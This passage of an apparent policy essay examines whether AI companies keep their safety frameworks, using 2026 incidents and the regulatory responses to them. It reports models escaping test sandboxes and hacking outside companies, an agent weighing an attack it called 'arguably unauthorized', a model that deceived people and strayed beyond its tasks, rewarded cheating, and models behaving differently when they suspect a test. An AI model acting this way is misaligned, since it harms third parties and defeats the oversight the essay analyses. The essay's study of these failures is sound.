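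These legal grounds partly avoid a weakness of SB 53, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The state may not need to show that OpenAI broke a precise promise if it can show that a vague one misled the public. The nuisance claim depends on whether OpenAI's testing endangered the public, so the company could lose on it even if staff had followed every policy.

OpenAI replied in a statement to CNBC, quoted by Smalley, that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the suit singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

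### Intrusions at other companies

OpenAI has a point about its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's fuller account, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration left the tests connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

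OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, while Anthropic's models were in one that had been open from the start. Anthropic's failure looks more like an accidental gap between policy and practice, since the people who designed the tests believed the models were isolated. A technician could have found the problem beforehand by trying to open an outside website from the test environment. OpenAI's sandbox would have passed that check unless someone thought to attack the software service.

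Anthropic's models had also been given incorrect instructions, an excuse that OpenAI's models lacked. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but kept considering it.

Google later confirmed that its Gemini models had also entered real companies' systems during testing, according to *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Indian Express, 2026). There is no public record of the instructions and controls in the Google and Meta tests, so it is hard to say whether staff ignored a policy or followed one that didn't work.

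### When companies held back

The best evidence that these documents constrain companies is a company doing something expensive because of them. OpenAI says its framework led it to strengthen safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Its response to Astra in August 2026 was more expensive. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that the model might be Critical and began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

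Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company that wanted only to look safe could have chosen something cheaper. But OpenAI made these decisions just after the Hugging Face attack and cited both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons, so it is hard to say how much the framework influenced them.

OpenAI never completely stopped work on Astra. It continued smaller projects under stricter controls, then announced in a single post that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI may have prepared the safeguards early, as a careful company should. But a company that decides when to make a rating official can also delay it until the safeguards are ready, so that the duty to halt never takes effect.

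Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, now that its models were approaching the top thresholds. The attack had exposed faults that a new version could fix. But companies may also be tempted to relax their rules once the rules start to constrain them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development.

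A decision in September is stronger evidence that internal tests can stop a release. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

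OpenAI gave up a product launch over a flaw that the public might not have discovered for months. This is close to what US prosecutors look for when they ask whether a firm has ever stopped a deal because its compliance staff objected. Fear of another scandal may have influenced the decision as much as the written standard did, but without the tests, managers would have had less reason to worry. Outsiders haven't seen the pass mark, so they can't tell how bad a model has to be before it fails.

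Companies have also published findings that count against them. Anthropic called its own models' conduct misaligned, and OpenAI admitted that its training had rewarded cheating. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reported results that raised doubts about how well the company could monitor the model's reasoning, even though it was relying on such monitoring to prevent another attack. A company whose documents were only for show would have little reason to draw attention to these problems. It might still admit some faults to make the rest of its account more believable, especially if it expected investigators to find them anyway.

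### Counting kept promises

Researchers have done little systematic work on whether AI companies keep their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the US government had obtained from them in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

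The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it would get a zero, and one with weak controls can score well by publishing a great deal. OpenAI's top score came less than a year before the attack. The study is better evidence of how far outsiders can verify the promises than of how many the companies broke.

Outsiders can easily count how many companies published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, but measuring how often staff follow them would require records that companies keep private.

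The disclosed intrusions can't fill that gap. They prove that models can get out of test environments at several leading companies and that staff can miss or misjudge the warnings, but they don't show how often this happens. If OpenAI lost control 80 times, the rate would be one in 12,500 over a million test runs, but one in 125 over 10,000 runs. Even the correct rate could mislead, because a single incident may involve a thousand agents and the total depends on what the company counts as losing control.

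Comparing companies by their number of disclosed incidents would be even worse. KQED reports that SB 53 requires companies to disclose only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED warned that other companies' silence didn't mean they had none. Meta and Google confirmed theirs soon after. A company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't look, just as a good compliance programme can make a firm's record look worse.

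Successes are even less visible. If an engineer sees an agent probing its sandbox and stops the test, as the company's policy requires, there is no victim and probably no news story. The public cases therefore overrepresent spectacular failures and include only the few successes that companies chose to announce or reporters discovered.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run automated searches over a company's training data to count similar incidents.

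One of OpenAI's new rules would be easier to check than anything in its earlier frameworks. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor with the alert log and the times at which runs stopped could work out how often staff paused the activity. In the same records from June, the auditor would see that staff correctly traced an alert to OpenAI's own agents and allowed a test to continue.

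## How regulators are checking AI companies behind the documents

An alert log helps a regulator only if an official obtains it and reads it properly. Officials have had only a few months to try this with the largest AI developers. But New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and state officials have checked how well the city enforced its law.

### New York's law on hiring software

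The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an employer that uses software to score job candidates to have an independent auditor test the software every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

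*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the required tests as a minimum. The law sets no lowest acceptable ratio, so an employer that publishes a bad result has still complied. The result might, however, help someone sue for discrimination under another law.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look up 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to candidates.

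The other 95% may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion. An employer can decide that its recruiters' opinions count as much as the score, and post nothing. An outsider can't tell this employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

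Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination cases. This may be a selection effect, because an employer whose audit goes badly has a reason to stop using the software or to decide that the law doesn't cover it, and only stopping would help candidates.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed the agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies that the agency had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

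If all 17 were real, the agency caught about 6% of the violations. Some may have had innocent explanations, but even if only half were real, the agency missed most of them. According to the comptroller's summary, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had the most trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency did little checking on its own initiative and reviewed the audits poorly. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

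The audits also vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that under the city's rules, auditors or whoever sets their standards largely decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out data from certain periods if it discloses this.

California's SB 53 gives AI developers less room to opt out, because revenue and computing power determine which companies it fully covers. But a company can still decide that one of its own safeguards doesn't apply to a particular model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project could dispute that decision because OpenAI had published its reasoning. If a company makes the same decision in a private meeting, a regulator who reads only published documents won't learn of it.

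### Subpoenas

Officials can use a subpoena, a legal order, to demand private records. After the Hugging Face attack, several US states did this under their consumer protection powers.

On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve 11 kinds of record. These included OpenAI's procedures for keeping tests safe, records of any earlier intrusions by its models, the notes its agents had left for each other, and any complaints or recommendations from staff about safeguards. The letter also asked OpenAI to stop its hacking tests until it could show that it ran them responsibly.

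Alabama followed with a subpoena later that month. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that two of the subpoena's 16 requests were about other incidents. The state also asked for records of how the models behaved and an account of the damage, according to a CNN report carried by KION. OpenAI told CNN that it would give the authorities a technical report when its review was complete, and that it would publish its findings.

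Regulators can use staff complaints to tell an honest failure from cosmetic compliance, because the complaints show what managers knew at the time. A report that the company writes after an accident is weaker evidence, because the company chooses what to include.

But regulators' requests for employees' complaints may discourage employees from making them. Alabama wanted the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. An engineer who expects her name to end up in a lawsuit may mention the next problem in conversation instead of writing it down, and her managers may prefer that. This is an example of Garrett and Mitchell's compliance trap. The 15 states told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, but their letter can't guarantee that it won't.

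California's experience shows how little a subpoena may produce at first. Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI because the company had signed a binding agreement when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. By early September 2026 Bonta was investigating the attack, and at the end of the month his office announced a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

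California sued 47 days after it says it served that subpoena. The Attorney General says in the complaint that OpenAI had sent only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, which described selected incidents in general terms. The state alleges in the complaint that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). It also accuses the company of obstruction (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

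This is one side's account, and companies often negotiate over a broad subpoena for longer than 47 days. If it is accurate, the state had received mostly what OpenAI had already told other people. That material would not show what staff said to each other in May and June, when they saw the warnings. The internal committee's minutes might show that, and a court can order OpenAI to produce them.

A court order takes time, and the company keeps working in the meantime. According to the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, the day after California served its subpoena.

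### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission can investigate further without suing. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer complies, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the EU market.

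Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales. A company with sales of $10 billion could owe $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Act also allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers, so a company risks a fine if it answers the Commission with blog posts.

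The Commission has started by asking AI companies for information. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave it documents voluntarily after their models broke into outside systems. According to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

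In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc reports that it may open formal investigations in December or January.

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research. Both sets of intrusions happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption may also be a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part and was already on sale, than for the research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

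If the exemption covers all such tests, the Commission could inspect a finished model but not the place where containment failed. SB 53's incident-reporting rules have a similar gap. An exemption designed for ordinary product research fits AI badly because a model can break into someone's computer before its developer sells it.

### Tests by the British government

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models that companies agree to give it. This lets it check a company's rating of a model without relying on the company's own tests.

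In December 2026 the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. It said this supported OpenAI's decision to rate them Critical. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the test doesn't show that they could take over a well-defended company's network.

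A company has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is. Outside testing would therefore be more useful when a company says a model is *below* a threshold, as OpenAI did when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. But the institute can't force a developer to share a model for testing.

### When a model suspects a test

Outside testers also face a problem that inspectors of boilers and meat plants don't, because an AI model may detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen's cars did something similar, but its engineers had written software for that purpose, whereas an AI model can do it without its developer intending it. A developer can therefore run an honest test, report the result truthfully and still mislead the regulator.

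A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects some results more than others. If a model breaks into a network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. If it fails, it may have held back. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are less reliable, because a model that suspects a test may follow rules it would ignore elsewhere.

The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

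Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of real tasks, when it doesn't suspect a test, but in only 0.5% of tasks when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the tester will see violations in about 0.7% of runs and conclude that the model is about seven times safer than it is. The tester could count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but that would leave 40 runs out of 1,000, and there would be about a 13% chance that the model followed the rules in all 40.

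The 96% figure doesn't show that anything like this happened. A model can note that it may be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The figure also comes from one model in one set of tests. To interpret it, we would need to know how often the same model notes this during ordinary work. If it does so almost as often, the tests may be a fair sample of its behaviour. Even a lower figure wouldn't be entirely reassuring, because a model may not write down everything that affects what it does.

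Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, as may have happened when Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into outside companies. A regulator therefore can't correct test results by assuming that suspicion always improves behavior. It needs evidence from real work, which it can get from company records or the people who see them.

### Protection for insiders

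SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing some employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists.

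The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

These special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the internal software service where OpenAI's agents left their notes might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer if they reported a suspected breach of SB 53, but not necessarily if they reported a danger that didn't involve breaking the law.

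A policy-practice gap is safer for employees to report than a means-ends gap. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, so any employee who sees the company ignoring it can report a violation of the law. An employee who thinks the company is following a framework that doesn't work has to argue that the danger is catastrophic, and SB 53 protects them only if their job includes dealing with risk. SB 53 also offers no reward for reporting, unlike the health-care fraud laws under which employees exposed a much larger share of frauds.

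### Reviewing the framework

Regulators could learn more by sending someone to inspect the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent third party assess whether a company follows its safety framework. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which looks for gaps between policy and practice, from an adequacy review, which looks for gaps between means and ends by assessing whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, are good enough for the risk. OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed a compliance review in June 2026. An adequacy reviewer would have had to attack the sandbox, and might still have missed the flaws the agents found.

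Compliance reviews are cheaper and easier to agree on, but they work badly with vague promises. The reviewer could sort every promise into kept, broken or too vague to judge, and publish all three totals. A company would then gain less from vague wording, because the public could see how many of its promises were too vague to judge.

Reviewers also need access to information that a company has good reasons to guard, such as security plans and unreleased models. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, a risk that Homewood and colleagues acknowledge. A company can also cite this risk to hide embarrassing records. A regulator could let reviewers read sensitive files on the company's premises and keep the details out of the published report.

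### Evaluators inside the company

In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would place evaluators inside the leading companies. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training.

An evaluator who works in the building every day would see how the company ordinarily behaves, including tests that it leaves out of its reports. But the evaluator would need enough expertise to question the company's plan, whereas the resident inspectors in US meat plants could judge only whether a plant followed its plan.

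OpenAI's own staff saw warnings in May and June, and the tests continued. An embedded evaluator would have made a difference only if they had recognised the danger and had either the authority to stop the test or a duty to tell a regulator who could. Braithwaite's 1982 proposal placed such a duty on a company's own inspectors. Evaluators may also come to see things as their hosts do, which is a reason to rotate them.

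### Who chooses the checker

The value of any of these checks depends on who chooses the checker and what the checker may see.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker can see |
|---|---|---|
| New York bias audit | The employer | The data used for the audit |
| METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | The agents' behaviour over seven days that OpenAI selected |
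| Framework review commissioned by a company | The company | Whatever the company agrees to |
| UK AI Security Institute test | The British government | Models that companies provide |
| State subpoena | The state | What the company hands over, or a court orders it to |
| European Commission evaluation | The Commission | The model, and its source code on request |

A company that commissions its own review can choose a friendly reviewer. An AI regulator could instead assign reviewers at random, as in the Gujarat trial, and pay them from a fee on every large developer, but it would have far fewer reviewers to choose from. Few people can judge whether a sandbox will contain an advanced model, and many of them have worked for the companies or advised them, as SaferAI advised G42.

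The regulator also couldn't recheck a reviewer's opinion of a company's safeguards the way engineers in Gujarat rechecked emissions. Assigning reviewers at random would therefore remove a reason for them to be lenient, but it wouldn't show whether their opinions were right.

### Monitoring during training

Records of what models do during training and internal work are easier to recheck. They also partly avoid the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested, because they cover real tasks as well as tests. In August 2026 OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever its Astra model used tools. A law could require every large developer to do the same, keep the logs and show them to a regulator.

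Johnson reports that METR told Congress many companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. A log with no alerts could therefore mean either that the models behaved well or that the monitoring system missed their misbehavior.

A regulator could test a company's monitor by planting recordings of known misconduct among the ordinary ones and counting how many it flags. If the monitor flagged 45 out of 50, the regulator would have a rough measure of its accuracy, and could repeat the test whenever the company changed the monitor. The recordings would have to be new to the company. For example, OpenAI's monitors may now detect the Hugging Face attack but still miss a different one.
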